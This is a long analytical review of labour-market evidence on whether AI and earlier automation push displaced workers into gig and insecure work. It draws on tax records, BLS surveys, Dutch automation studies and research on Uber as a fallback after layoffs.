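BLS ran its own supplement again in May 2017 and got 10.1 percent, slightly less than in 2005. After reviewing the evidence, Katz and Krueger revised their conclusion in 2019 to a modest rise of one or two percentage points. The labour market was weaker in 2015 than in 2017, and some people take contract work when they can't find anything else. The two surveys also found their respondents in different ways. But Katz and Krueger found a stronger upward trend in the CPS among people who answered for themselves.

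The original finding of a surge was mostly wrong, though the official figures probably miss some growth. Garin and colleagues similarly conclude from this literature that survey estimates of gig work depend heavily on the exact wording of the questions. An online poll that finds a huge rise in side work since ChatGPT's release should get the same scrutiny that Katz and Krueger gave their own result. For example, Owens mentions an American Staffing Association survey in which 64 percent of adults were looking for a second job or side hustle, but the share who have one has hardly changed.

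The latest supplement, from July 2023, put independent contractors at 7.4 percent of employment, up from 6.9 percent in 2017, and workers who expected their jobs to end at 4.3 percent, up from 3.8 percent. Temporary agency work became less common. Jones, in *The Rise of Portfolio Careers*, cites an estimate from the Gig Economy Data Hub that 10.2 percent of workers have an alternative arrangement as their main job, almost the same as the 2017 figure. All these percentages cover main jobs only, so the supplement's headline figures count a teacher who delivers groceries in the evening only as a teacher.

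### Platform work in tax records

Tax forms avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on anyone's memory. When an American company pays a contractor, it generally has to send a Form 1099 to both the contractor and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Garin and colleagues identified more than 90 labour platforms and counted the people who received a 1099 from any of them.

| Year | People with a platform 1099 | Change on previous year |
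| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2.0 million | |
| 2017 | 1.4 million | −0.6 million |
| 2018 | 1.5 million | +0.1 million |
| 2019 | 1.8 million | +0.4 million |
| 2020 | 3.0 million | +1.2 million |
| 2021 | 5.0 million | +2.0 million |
| 2022 | 5.2 million | +0.3 million |
| 2023 | 5.6 million | +0.3 million |

The big jump in gig work came in 2020 and 2021, and growth then returned to roughly its earlier pace. Most of the new workers were in transport and delivery, and Garin and colleagues attribute the surge mainly to food and grocery delivery. Chicago's own count of ride-hailing drivers fell by about 60 percent in 2020 and was still about 20 percent below its 2019 level in 2024. Women's share of transport and delivery workers rose from 36 to 44 percent between 2019 and 2021. The work also spread into rural states that had never had much ride-hailing.

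Most app-based gig workers do a limited amount of this work. Nearly all the growth in their number was among those who took in under $20,000 a year from the apps, before fuel and other costs.

Administrative data can miss gig workers when platforms change whom they report. In 2017, 600,000 people seemed to vanish from the data. Until then, most large platforms had sent a tax form to everyone they paid. From 2017, some sent one type, the 1099-K, only to people above the legal threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions. Actual growth in gig work was slowing at the time, but Garin and colleagues estimate that the threshold removed nearly a million workers a year from the data.

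The same rule can also make existing gig workers look new. Suppose a man earned $12,000 a year from ride-hailing from 2017 to 2019. He would have received no 1099-K, so he would be missing from the count unless the company also sent him a separate form for bonuses. In 2020 he switches to a delivery app and again earns $12,000. Delivery companies mostly use a different form, with a $600 threshold, so he now appears to be one of the pandemic's new gig workers. Garin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many people were in this position. This probably doesn't explain the whole jump, though, since they estimate that the threshold hid about a million people and the count rose by more than three million.

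The pandemic prevented the IRS from processing all the paper 1099s for 2019, so the raw data undercount contractors outside the platforms that year. This makes freelancing appear to collapse in 2019 and boom in 2020. Garin and colleagues compare with 2018 instead, or multiply the 2019 count by 1.3.

After these corrections, gig work as a whole has grown much less than platform work. Among people who file business income on their tax returns, the number of contractors outside the platforms fell by 11.5 percent between 2018 and 2023. The share of the workforce with any 1099 contract work rose from 10.8 percent to 11.3 percent over the same period. Adding back the workers missing from the 2018 count because of the threshold raises the earlier figure to 11.2 percent, which removes most of the increase. These workers also depend less on contract work, as the share who were mainly self-employed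 fell from 45 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2023.

*Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2022) likewise found that, outside platform transport, the share of people whose main job is gig work had stayed roughly constant. The delivery boom has mostly added side income.

### When taxpayers change what they report

Companies file 1099s, but workers report self-employment profits on their own tax returns. The share of the workforce reporting these profits to the IRS rose by about 20 percent after 2000 and peaked in 2014 at just under 12 percent, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Surveys over the same period showed no growth.

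Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025) show in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* why the growth in self-employment after 2005 should not be treated as growth in gig work. Payments that companies reported making to contractors did not rise in step with self-employment. The growth came mainly from low earners who reported income that no company had reported for them, and who stood to gain from reporting it.

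The Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal payment that rises with earnings for the lowest earners up to a limit, can give people a reason to declare self-employment income. While the credit is rising, a parent with two children gets about 40 cents for each extra dollar earned, and self-employment tax takes back about 14 cents. A mother who earned $3,000 looking after other people's children could therefore gain several hundred dollars by declaring it. If she has done this work for years and only now learns about the credit, the tax data will show a new self-employed worker although her work has not changed.

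To separate changes in reporting from changes in work, Garin, Jackson and Koustas studied people whose tax incentives changed at the end of the year, when it was too late to work more or less. Only those with a reason to report more self-employment income did so. An earlier version of their paper, *New gig work or changes in reporting?*, attributed as much as 59 percent of the growth in self-employment rates to changes in reporting.

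The opposite error is common among app workers. In 2018 about 70 percent of people with a platform 1099 filed the forms for self-employment income, but by 2023 only 55 percent did. Some of those who didn't file may have had no profit after expenses, and others were probably new to self-employment and didn't know the rules. A count of platform workers based on tax returns alone would have missed almost half of them in 2023.

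### Britain and the European Union

Comparable data are more limited outside the United States. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted roughly 1.2 to 1.3 million people with second jobs in its Labour Force Survey in 2024 and 2025, a little under 4 percent of people in work. The share was higher in the 1990s. So few households were responding to the survey by 2023 that the ONS suspended its main estimates that October. This makes AI's effects harder to study, because a modest shift in the number of second jobs since then could easily come from changes made to fix the survey.

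Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran a pilot survey on platform work in 17 European countries in 2022. It found that 3.0 percent of people aged 15 to 64 had done at least an hour of such work in the previous year. The same share across the whole EU would be between eight and nine million people. The European Commission used an estimate of 28 million when it proposed new rules for platforms in 2021. Platform work can't have shrunk by two thirds in a year, so most of the difference must come from definitions and survey methods. A single pilot also can't show whether platform work is growing or shrinking.

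### Is there a bend after late 2022?

The number of multiple jobholders jumped just after ChatGPT came out, from 7.67 million in November 2022 to 8.02 million in December, according to YCharts' *US Employed Persons*, which republishes BLS data. But BLS asks about the week that includes the 12th of the month, and hardly any employers can have replaced staff with ChatGPT within twelve days of its release.

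Over a longer period, the number of multiple jobholders has risen more smoothly. The monthly counts averaged 7.6 million in 2022, and the annual average was 8.1 million in 2023, 8.4 million in 2024 and 8.8 million in 2025. Growth was a little faster in 2023 than in the next two years. Advisor Perspectives, a financial news site, dates the steady increase to 2021, which is too early for AI to be the cause. In November 2026 the adjusted count was 8.85 million, about the same as the 2025 average, even though AI had become far more capable in the meantime.

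Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, calculates that the number of self-employed people without an incorporated business was 4.0 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, and has since fallen by 3.4 percent. Baker suggests that rising premiums for individually bought health insurance may be pushing people towards jobs with cover. The number of people in involuntary part-time work also fell, by about 350,000 between July and November 2026, to 4.5 million.

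Multiple jobholding has become more common among young workers. In 2023, 4.8 percent of employed people aged 20 to 24 had more than one job, slightly below the average for all ages. In November 2026 the figure was 6.3 percent, well above the average, and it had risen over the previous year while the overall rate fell. Nearly all of that one-year rise was among young women, whose rate went from 7.5 to 8.2 percent, while the rate for young men stayed at 4.5 percent. These estimates are imprecise because they cover a small group in a sample survey, and students and recent graduates have many reasons to combine jobs.

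No public source yet covers gig work itself over the same period. The platform tax records end in 2023, the latest BLS supplement is from July 2023, and the linked payroll series ends in 2018. AI improved most in the three years since 2023, and the only ongoing count for those years is the monthly survey, which missed most of the earlier delivery boom.

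## Earlier automation: what happened to displaced workers

The data on earlier automation are better than any yet available for AI. In the Netherlands, researchers have combined tax records, which track almost every employee from job to job, with data on each firm's automation spending. Long-serving staff at firms that automated lost income over the next five years, but very few became self-employed. The evidence on temporary and part-time contracts is weaker and comes mostly from other studies.

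### Dutch firms that automated

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studies private Dutch firms outside finance from 2000 to 2016. It measures what each firm paid outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Firms tend to spend this money in bursts. A 2020 draft of the paper defines an "automation event" as a firm's automation spending, relative to its other costs, reaching at least three times the usual level. About 29 percent of the 35,567 firms had one.

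Bessen and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare workers at firms that automated with workers at firms that did so at least five years later. They chose this comparison because firms that automate were already growing faster than firms that don't. They matched the workers on industry, year and previous pay, and their main results cover only people who had been with the firm for three years or more.

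In the year of the event, the pay of workers at automating firms fell 1 percent behind that of the comparison group, and the gap widened to 3 percent by the fifth year. The draft adds these losses up to 10 percent of one year's pay, or about 4,000 euros. The published figure is 9 percent. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the loss. The draft also gives these results:

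| Outcome | Workers at firms that automated later | Effect of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the firm, in the fifth year | 8.8% | +3.9 points |
| Days without work, over five years | 82 | +13 |
| In early retirement, in the fifth year | 1.7% | +0.3 points |
| Self-employed, in the fifth year | 5.2% | +0.3 points |

Automation added about three people to the self-employed for every 1,000 long-serving workers. Some of them may have opened a shop or a consultancy, so the number who moved into gig work is probably smaller.

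Temporary work is harder to judge because the main results don't cover contract types. They don't cover second jobs either. For almost the whole period, Dutch law limited temporary contracts to three years, so nearly everyone in the main sample would have had a permanent one. Those who left gave up that security, and their next job may well have started on a temporary contract. Recent hires, who include most temporary staff, had no clear loss of income. Bessen and colleagues suggest that newer staff adapt more easily, or that firms hired them with the new technology in mind.

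They attribute the income loss mainly to days without work, since daily pay did not clearly fall among people who had a job. But thirteen days without work is at most 5 percent of a working year, which would explain only about half of the 10 percent loss. A fall in daily pay too small for the study to detect could explain the rest. The data contain days but not hours, so shorter shifts would look the same as lower hourly pay.

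Losses were larger for older and middle-educated workers and in smaller firms. The losses were slightly smaller when the researchers left out firms where a new high earner, possibly a new manager, had recently arrived. Some of the departures may therefore be due to a change of management rather than the technology.

The type of employer also matters. Roesch (2024), in *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, used similar Dutch data and found that bursts of automation led to a separation rate of 24 percent at multinationals and 11 percent at domestic firms. Among workers who stayed, wages then grew 2 percent at multinationals and fell 1.4 percent at domestic firms. Greater use of flexible contracts at multinationals did not explain the difference. In Portugal, Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm Size and Skill Groups*, found that automation created jobs in small firms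 and cut them in larger ones. Long-serving workers in small firms could still lose most, because a growing firm can hire new people while existing staff leave.

### Robots and the people who work near them

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied only industrial robots, again in the Netherlands, from 2009 to 2020. They used trade data to find firms that had imported robots. Only 218 of about 47,000 firms had, but these were large and employed 6.8 percent of the workers.

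When researchers followed the same people over time, they found that hourly pay fell by about 1 percent for manual workers in routine jobs after their firm adopted robots, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and rose by 1.5 percent for other workers. Estimates that did not track individuals showed a fall of about 5 percent and a rise of 3.5 percent. Much of this larger apparent effect reflected who worked at these firms, which already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do.

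Job losses were also hard to find. On average, existing staff were about as likely to be in work as before, although routine manual workers did about 1.2 percentage points worse than their colleagues. Existing employees' hours fell by an average of about 2 percent, or roughly 40 hours a year. A drop that small could reflect lost overtime as easily as a move to part-time work.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen think strict Dutch rules on dismissal partly explain why so few people lost their jobs. The employment figures also leave out the self-employed, so a welder who left to work for himself would count as neither employed nor unemployed.

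Some of the harm may fall on people whose employer never bought a robot. When robot adopters gained a larger share of an industry's sales, their competitors cut back. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms) in rivals' adoption reduced hours at a firm without robots by 6 percent. A study that follows only the staff of automating firms would miss these losses.

Results for whole regions vary by country. In their review of earlier research, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen report that American areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and pay. German manufacturing workers were also harmed, but employers outside manufacturing hired enough people to offset the lost jobs.

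### Why a lost job can mean lower pay for years

American workers who lose a job often earn less for many years afterwards. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of this fall in earnings. They estimated how much technology had changed each occupation from the skills requested in nearly all online job adverts.

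Suppose an engineering firm loses a contract and lays off a technical draughtsman. He looks for similar work, but the advertised jobs now require 3D modelling software he has never used. He takes a job at a print shop, where he can still use his eye for layout, and earns $10,000 a year less. If technological change accounted for the average share of his loss, that would be $4,500.

This man did not lose his job to a machine. Braxton and Taska's 45 percent describes what happens after people lose their jobs for any reason, not the share of layoffs that technology causes. In a later summary of the research, Braxton and Taska add that the result comes from workers who leave the occupations most exposed to technological change. Workers who can't do the new version of their old job move to an occupation where their skills are still useful but pay is lower.

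This is compatible with the Dutch finding that daily pay did not clearly fall, because most of the workers in Bessen and colleagues' study stayed where they were. If one in ten had left because of automation and taken a 10 percent pay cut, average pay would have fallen by only 1 percent. Braxton and Taska looked only at people who had lost their jobs, so their average did not include workers who stayed.

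A worker can earn less and still have a secure job. The draughtsman may have a permanent contract at the print shop, with regular hours and health insurance. The 45 percent figure is therefore good evidence that technology can make people poorer after a layoff, but it doesn't measure how many of them end up in temporary jobs or gigs.

### Automation and American wages since 1980

In 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo, who developed the task model, estimated how automation had changed the American wage structure, meaning how much some groups of workers earn compared with others. They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes between 1980 and 2016 to falling relative wages among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. The real earnings of men without a high-school diploma, for example, fell by 15 percent over roughly this period.

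They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether people were born in the United States, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over:

task displacement = sum over all industries of (share of the group's pay from the industry × how concentrated the group is in that industry's routine jobs × fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

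Suppose a group earns 30 percent of its pay in car factories, and its car workers are twice as likely as the average car worker to have a routine job. If automation reduces the industry's labour share by 20 percent, the group's task displacement is 0.3 × 2 × 0.2 = 12 percent, assuming no automation in the other industries where its members work. Groups with greater task displacement had slower wage growth.

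The main objection, as with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of displacement since 1947, is that some of the fall in an industry's labour share may be due to weaker unions or less competition between firms, not automation. The link between task displacement and wages held when they controlled for market power and falling union membership. They also used a narrower measure, based on the part of the fall that robots, specialised machinery and software could explain.

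The estimate has two other limits. It compares groups with one another, so it can explain why factory workers fell behind graduates but not why pay in general grew slowly. It also compares different people over time, such as men in their thirties in 1980 and men in their thirties in 2016, and doesn't measure whether their jobs were secure. Automation probably did a great deal to widen pay gaps, but the estimate is not evidence that automation pushed people into precarious work.

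### Temporary and part-time contracts in Europe

Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024) test that most directly in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*. Using the EU's labour force survey for 13 countries, they counted workers on temporary contracts who wanted permanent ones, part-timers who wanted full-time jobs, and others who wanted more hours. In the average group, the share of workers in at least one of these situations rose from 10.7 percent in 2006 to about 12.8 percent in 2018.

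Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Lewandowski and Szymczak compared groups of workers rather than individuals, with 30 groups in each country. Firms might buy robots because of local labour shortages or other conditions that also affect contracts, so they predicted each group's exposure from the spread of robots in the country that led robot adoption in each industry.

Groups of workers more exposed to robots saw larger increases in insecure work. The clearest effect was on unwanted temporary contracts, which let firms cut staff when the contracts end. Results for involuntary part-time work depended on the method, and software and databases had no clear effect on insecure work overall.

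Robots had a modest effect. The paper's abstract attributes 1 to 2 percentage points of insecure employment to them, but the country-by-country estimates are smaller, ranging from a reduction of about 0.5 points in Belgium, Germany and Sweden to an increase of just over 0.6 points in the Netherlands and Greece. Technology explains only about 4 percent of the differences between countries in how insecure work changed. The results exclude self-employment because the survey data don't distinguish people who chose it from those whose employers pushed them into it.

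Damiani and Pompei (2022), in *Robots, skills and temporary jobs*, studied Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom and found that the effect of robots on temporary work depended on the industry and the worker's skills. In industries where innovation relies on knowledge built up inside the firm, robots made highly skilled workers less likely to have temporary contracts and had no significant effect on other workers. In industries where firms mostly buy in that knowledge, robots made temporary contracts more likely for medium- and high-skilled workers but not for low-skilled workers. A firm has more reason to offer a permanent job to an engineer who knows its particular machines than to one who works with equipment that any supplier can explain.

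### Unions and dismissal rules

Trade unions seem to weaken the link between robots and insecure work. In Lewandowski and Szymczak's main estimate, the effect of robots on a group depends on the percentage of its members who belong to a union:

effect = 4.19 − 0.20 × union membership

The effect of robots on insecure work falls to zero when about 21 percent of the group are union members. At 8 percent, roughly the Spanish average, it is still almost two thirds as strong as in a group with no members. By the same formula, robots would reduce insecure work in Sweden, where membership was 58 percent. But this evidence is fragile, because the role of unions is no longer statistically significant if either Sweden or Romania is left out.

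Strict rules on dismissal protect people who already have permanent jobs, but they may also encourage a firm that expects to automate a task to hire temporary staff for it, because their contracts can be left to expire. Lewandowski and Szymczak found that the strictness of the law made no difference, but they could compare only 12 countries, which is too few to rule out an effect.

In most of the United States, employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so they have less need for temporary contracts. The same machine could therefore lead to layoffs in Ohio and to more temporary contracts in Spain. A study that counted only layoffs, or only temporary contracts, would miss the effect in one of the two places.

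### What carries over to AI

In the Dutch study, Bessen and colleagues found that workers left at a somewhat higher rate for years after automation, with no sudden mass layoff. This may be because permanent staff are costly to dismiss, or because firms took time to learn how to use the technology. AI may well displace workers at a similarly slow pace. If it does, its effects will be hard to see in monthly job figures, and a study that stops after a year will underestimate them.

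AI affects different workers, however. More than 80 percent of the workers in Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen's sample were men, whereas AI affects more desk jobs. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in rich countries 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed to AI, compared with 3.9 percent of men's, and that better-paid occupations are more exposed. Bessen and colleagues found losses across the sectors they studied, which included shops, offices and other services. But they left out finance, so their results don't cover bank staff or insurance clerks like those in the earlier examples.

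Office technology before AI did less harm. Dutch firms' heavy spending on computers did not cause income losses for their staff, and Lewandowski and Szymczak's result for software and databases points the same way. These findings don't show that desk workers have little to fear from AI. The Dutch computer figures left out software, without which a computer can't do anyone's job. Older office programs also usually needed a person to write the letter or decide the claim, whereas a language model can do both.

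AI can also spread faster than robots. The Netherlands had 12 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 68 in 2014 and 209 in 2020. Almost 40 percent of Americans were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to a figure del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite. Using a chatbot at home doesn't automate a job, but a firm that wants to automate one with AI doesn't have to wait for machines to be delivered and installed.

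The speed of displacement matters because new jobs can take a long time to appear. Esposito and Zhang compared American industries with different exposure to automation as computers spread. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, jobs at firms that existed before 1977 had fallen behind by about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 workforce by 1982, while newer firms had made up less than 1 percent. By 1998 the newer firms seemed to have replaced almost two thirds of the older firms' shortfall, but the estimates for that year are too imprecise to be sure. If AI displaces people faster than computers did and new firms still take a decade or two to grow, more people will need something to live on until new jobs appear.

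The Dutch workers had more help after losing a job than most Americans would. Until 2015, the Netherlands paid unemployment benefit for up to 38 months, depending on work history, while most American states stop paying after 26 weeks. For most of the study period, Dutch workers also couldn't sign up to drive or deliver for an app, as an American who loses an office job to AI now can.

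## Gig work as a fallback after a layoff

Uber reached American cities at different times, so researchers can compare people who lost a job while it was available with people who lost one before it arrived. Access to the app helped laid-off workers keep up with their bills over the following year. But a study of tax records suggests that gig work left people with lower incomes two to four years later. Both studies test whether people who lose a job for any reason turn to gig work and how it affects them, but neither concerns AI.

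### Uber's arrival as a test

In *Gig labor*, Fos, Hamdi and colleagues (2025) studied whether laid-off people drive for Uber instead of claiming unemployment benefits or borrowing. They had no records of who drove, so they looked for people who could have driven. A 2021 draft of the paper describes the method in detail.

Fos and colleagues got most of their data from Equifax, a credit bureau that also handles benefit paperwork for employers. When somebody claims unemployment benefits, the state asks the former employer why the person left, and many employers pay Equifax to answer. Equifax holds the date and reason for close to a fifth of all American job separations, along with benefit payments and monthly credit records. The researchers added car registrations and the dates Uber launched in about 120 metropolitan areas between 2012 and 2016.

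The study included only layoffs that employers attributed to a lack of work or a problem at the firm, such as a cash shortage. It excluded resignations because someone who plans to resign might pay off debts first, which would distort the comparison. This left 19.6 million layoffs. The main sample was about 263,000, because it included only people who owned a car of a certain age, had a credit history and lived in an area that Uber eventually entered.

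The car's age mattered because Uber generally accepted only cars less than 15 years old. Fos and colleagues compared owners of cars aged 10 to 15 years with owners of cars aged 15 to 20 years. After a layoff, owners of the older cars had to find another vehicle before they could start driving for Uber.

The method adds a third comparison to a difference-in-differences. In this invented example, each figure is the rise in the share of people who are behind on a debt after a layoff.

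| | Newer car (Uber accepts it) | Older car (Uber refuses it) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City without Uber | +3.0 points | +4.0 points | −1.0 |
| City with Uber | +2.0 points | +3.5 points | −1.5 |
| Difference | −1.0 | −0.5 | **−0.5** |

Each of the four main cells shows the change in missed payments after a layoff. Among owners of newer cars, missed payments rose by 1 point less in the city with Uber. But Uber entered the largest cities first, and new jobs may be easier to find there. Missed payments also rose by 0.5 points less in that city among owners of older cars, even though they couldn't drive for Uber.

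Comparing the two groups of owners within the Uber city has a different problem, which is that owners of newer cars may have had more savings to begin with. They did better by 1.5 points in that city, but they also did better by 1 point where there was no Uber. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 0.5 points, the estimate of Uber's effect.

The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the two groups of car owners would have stayed the same without Uber. The gap did not change in the quarters before Uber arrived, and Uber's arrival did not change the credit scores or debts of the people losing their jobs. The results could still be biased if a local boom favoured owners of newer cars from the month Uber launched, but this would have to happen in many cities at different dates.

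### What changed for people who could drive

Laid-off workers with access to Uber borrowed less, missed fewer payments and were less likely to receive benefits. The Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* reports the published figures, which differ slightly from those in the draft.

| Effect of access to Uber after a layoff | 2021 draft | Published in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
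| Likelihood of receiving unemployment benefits | −3.8% | −3.3% |
| Total debt | −$789 | −$689 |
| Likelihood of being behind on a debt | −3.8% | −4.9% |

The percentages are relative, so the effects are smaller than they may look. In the draft, 13.7 percent of laid-off workers were behind on at least one debt in a given month, so a 3.8 percent reduction is about half a percentage point, or five in every 1,000 workers.

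These are averages over everyone with a suitable car, and most of those people probably never drove. If 50 in every 1,000 drove and they account for the whole effect, the drivers' risk of missing a payment fell by 10 percentage points. If 200 drove, it fell by 2.5 points. Nobody outside Uber knows how many drove. Jordan Nickerson, one of the researchers, told Foster School of Business that "we can't properly gauge the magnitude".

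Some of the draft's details don't fit well with the simplest explanation, that people drove to avoid living on their credit cards. Card balances hardly changed, and $507 of the $789 drop in borrowing came from home loans, which include borrowing against the value of a house. The drop in missed payments, however, was almost entirely on credit cards. The credit records also don't show whether people borrowed less because they had more income or because they spent less.

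The evidence that people used Uber as a stopgap is stronger. The effects were smaller, but still present, among roughly 135,000 workers who were back in an ordinary job within a year, and they also appeared in richer neighbourhoods. MIT Sloan, describing an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effects were strongest where unemployment had risen most.

The level of state unemployment benefits also seems to matter. In January 2014 the maximum weekly payment was $235 in Mississippi and $679 in Massachusetts, and Fos and colleagues cite an estimate that Uber drivers earned about $19 an hour in 2015. At that rate, a driver needed about 12 hours a week to match the maximum benefit in Mississippi and 36 hours in Massachusetts, before paying for petrol. The reductions in debt and missed payments were concentrated in states with low maximum benefits. The draft's estimates for benefit claims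 were too imprecise to show a difference between states with low and high maximums.

The published paper concludes only that Uber reduced people's reliance on benefits and debt, whereas the draft had called Uber's effect on labour markets "profound". The narrower claim fits the evidence better because the researchers did not observe what anyone earned from driving.

### The first year and the years after

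In a 2019 paper summarised by Fos and colleagues, Jackson, an economist at Michigan State University, used annual tax filings to follow people who had received unemployment benefits. Access to gig work raised their income in the first year. Two to four years after that, their income was lower than expected, which Jackson interprets as a sign that some had given up on returning to ordinary employment.

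This doesn't contradict the Uber study, which follows people for only 12 months after the layoff. A few people who stay in gig work can also pull down the long-run average, even if most leave once they find another job. Suppose 100 people lose jobs that paid $4,000 a month. Without a gig app, each lives on benefits of $1,800 a month for six months and then finds a job as good as the old one. With an app, all 100 drive instead and earn $2,600 a month after car costs. After six months, eighty take an ordinary job and twenty keep driving.

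| Income per person | First year | Each later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the app | $34,800 | $48,000 |
| With the app: 80 who return to ordinary jobs | $39,600 | $48,000 |
| With the app: 20 who keep driving | $31,200 | $31,200 |
| With the app: average of all 100 | $37,920 | $44,640 |

The app raises average income by $3,120 in the first year and lowers it by $3,360 in each later year. Some of the twenty may prefer driving, for instance because it fits around childcare, so a lower income doesn't prove they made a mistake. Others may have stopped applying for jobs, or found after a year that employers no longer wanted them.

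Fos and colleagues' test covers only people who found a new job within a year. It excludes anyone who stayed in gig work, so it can't show how common such cases are. The two studies also cover different people. Everyone in Jackson's study had received benefits, but only 13 percent of the workers in the Uber sample did so in the year after their layoff. Many of the others probably found work quickly, leaving them little time to settle into gig work.

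*Essays on Self-employment, the Gig Economy, and Labor Market Policy* (Choi, 2025) presents a model in which gig work insures people against losing their income but also draws labour into less productive work.

The long-run loss might be more common among people laid off because of AI. The layoffs in the Uber study happened between 2011 and 2016, while the American economy was recovering from a recession, and an accountant whose firm had lost a client could expect other firms to want an accountant. If insurers everywhere are using AI to settle claims, a claims clerk who drives for six months may find no similar jobs to return to. Braxton and Taska's finding that technological change deepens the earnings loss after a layoff is consistent with this. No one has yet repeated either gig study with workers displaced by AI.

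### Smaller losses, and people already out of work

Many people turn to gig work without losing their job. Dmitri Koustas, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied this using data from an online service that gathers people's financial accounts in one place. Fos and colleagues summarise his finding that ride-hailing served as a flexible second job when pay from the main job dropped, probably because the employer had cut hours. Driving replaced 73 percent of the lost income on average, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist.

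In a later paper, Koustas and others used tax records and found that people take up gig work around the time of major falls in their other income (abstract in Economist Writing Every Day, *Current Research on the Gig Economy*, 2021).

Gig work covers a cut in hours much better than the loss of a whole salary. Garin (2024) reports from tax data that most platform workers make less than $2,500 a year, much of which goes on petrol and car maintenance. An income of $2,500 would cover five months of the shop assistant's missing shifts, but less than three weeks of a $4,000-a-month salary. The figure is low partly because most of these people drive little, so it doesn't show what someone could earn by driving full time.

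Unemployed people also move into other kinds of insecure work. Katz and Krueger found in American survey data that people who had been unemployed were 7 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar workers to be in alternative work one to two and a half years later. Unemployment may not explain the whole gap, because people who lose jobs often differ from those who don't in ways a survey misses.

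Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues (2018), in *Unemployment and Online Labor*, studied an online platform for microtasks, which are small paid jobs done on a computer. Between 2011 and 2015, more Americans signed up and did tasks in areas where unemployment was rising, especially areas with many low-skilled workers. This suggests that an office worker without a car also has a fallback online.

Unemployment benefits reduce the need for gig work as a fallback. NBER's *The Evolving Role of Gig Work during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a summary of research by Garin and colleagues, reports that nearly 2.1 million people started platform work in 2020, twice as many as the year before. Yet each extra dollar of pandemic benefits reduced reported gig earnings by 48 cents. The Uber study also found that people claimed less in unemployment benefits when they could drive for Uber.

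Alexandrea Ravenelle, a sociologist who interviewed insecure workers during the pandemic, found that those who qualified for benefits had time to look for suitable work. Some left gig work for more stable, better-paid jobs. Interviews can't separate the effect of the benefits from that of the workers' earlier advantages, since qualifying usually required a steadier job history. But the pattern fits the theory that people who can't borrow or live on savings take whatever work they can start soonest.

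Official statistics miss part of this move into gig work. The economists Anat Bracha and Mary Burke asked people the standard questions that determine whether someone counts as employed, then asked about specific activities such as cleaning houses or driving for Uber. According to Axios' *America's gig workers are hiding in plain sight* (2023), some people whom the standard questions classified as unemployed or outside the labour force were earning money this way.

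### More drivers in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Goldman Sachs reported that hours worked on gig platforms had risen over the year while payroll growth slowed, according to Snow's Quartz article *When everybody becomes a gig worker*. The bank found that about one in five people who had lost a job, taken a pay cut or had their hours reduced in the previous two years had turned to gig work, and that they typically earned 50 to 65 percent of their former hourly pay.

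The one-in-five figure comes from Federal Reserve data that Goldman cited. It combines people who lost their jobs with people who kept them on lower pay, so it doesn't give the share of laid-off workers who start driving. It also doesn't show how many hours they work. According to Benzinga, a financial news company, gig work grew most in places where payroll growth had slowed.

This geographical pattern is good evidence that people use the apps when ordinary jobs are scarce, but it doesn't show why the jobs were scarce. Payrolls also grow more slowly when interest rates are high or when employers are unsure about future sales. Goldman Sachs' *There are Growing Signs of Weakness in the US Job Market* (2025) pointed to a low hiring rate that made it harder than usual for unemployed people to find work. A low hiring rate makes gig work more attractive to people who have been laid off, whether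 or not AI caused the layoff.

ADP Research, the research arm of the payroll company ADP, found that "gig employment" fell by 1.2 percent in the year to September 2025. ADP uses the term for self-employment in general, so work on the driving apps could have grown while other forms of self-employment shrank. The overall decline is evidence against a general move from payroll jobs into freelancing.

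For 2026, the most detailed figures come from Apptopia, a firm that estimates app use from a panel of about 15 million people. Miami Herald's *Why Gen Z is ditching internships for Uber, GoPuff this summer* (2026) reports them. Across six American delivery and ride-hailing apps, daily users were up 19 percent on a year earlier in the second quarter. Registrations by people aged 17 to 25 were up 8.4 percent by mid-May, and growth was much faster on some apps:

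| App | Growth in sign-ups, ages 17 to 25, over a year |
| --- | --- |
| GoPuff | 97.5% |
| Lyft | 70.3% |
| Uber | 27.4% |
| Shipt | 21.7% |

DoorDash, the largest app, has 57 percent of active workers but isn't in the table, which probably explains why the overall increase is so much smaller. The article also reports that growth in this age group doubled from 12 to 24 percent between May 2025 and May 2026, but doesn't explain how that fits with the 8.4 percent figure, so it's clearer that there was an increase than how large it was.

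The article links the sign-ups to AI because entry-level office jobs have become harder to get. Apptopia's figures don't test that link because they record sign-ups, but not what people did before or why they signed up. Many people aged 17 to 25 are students who want summer work. AI can't have displaced people who never had an office job, but it could still have affected them if firms stopped hiring beginners. Testing that would require each driver's field of study or previous occupation. Researchers could then see whether sign-ups rose faster among graduates heading for occupations exposed to AI than among trainee nurses in the same city.

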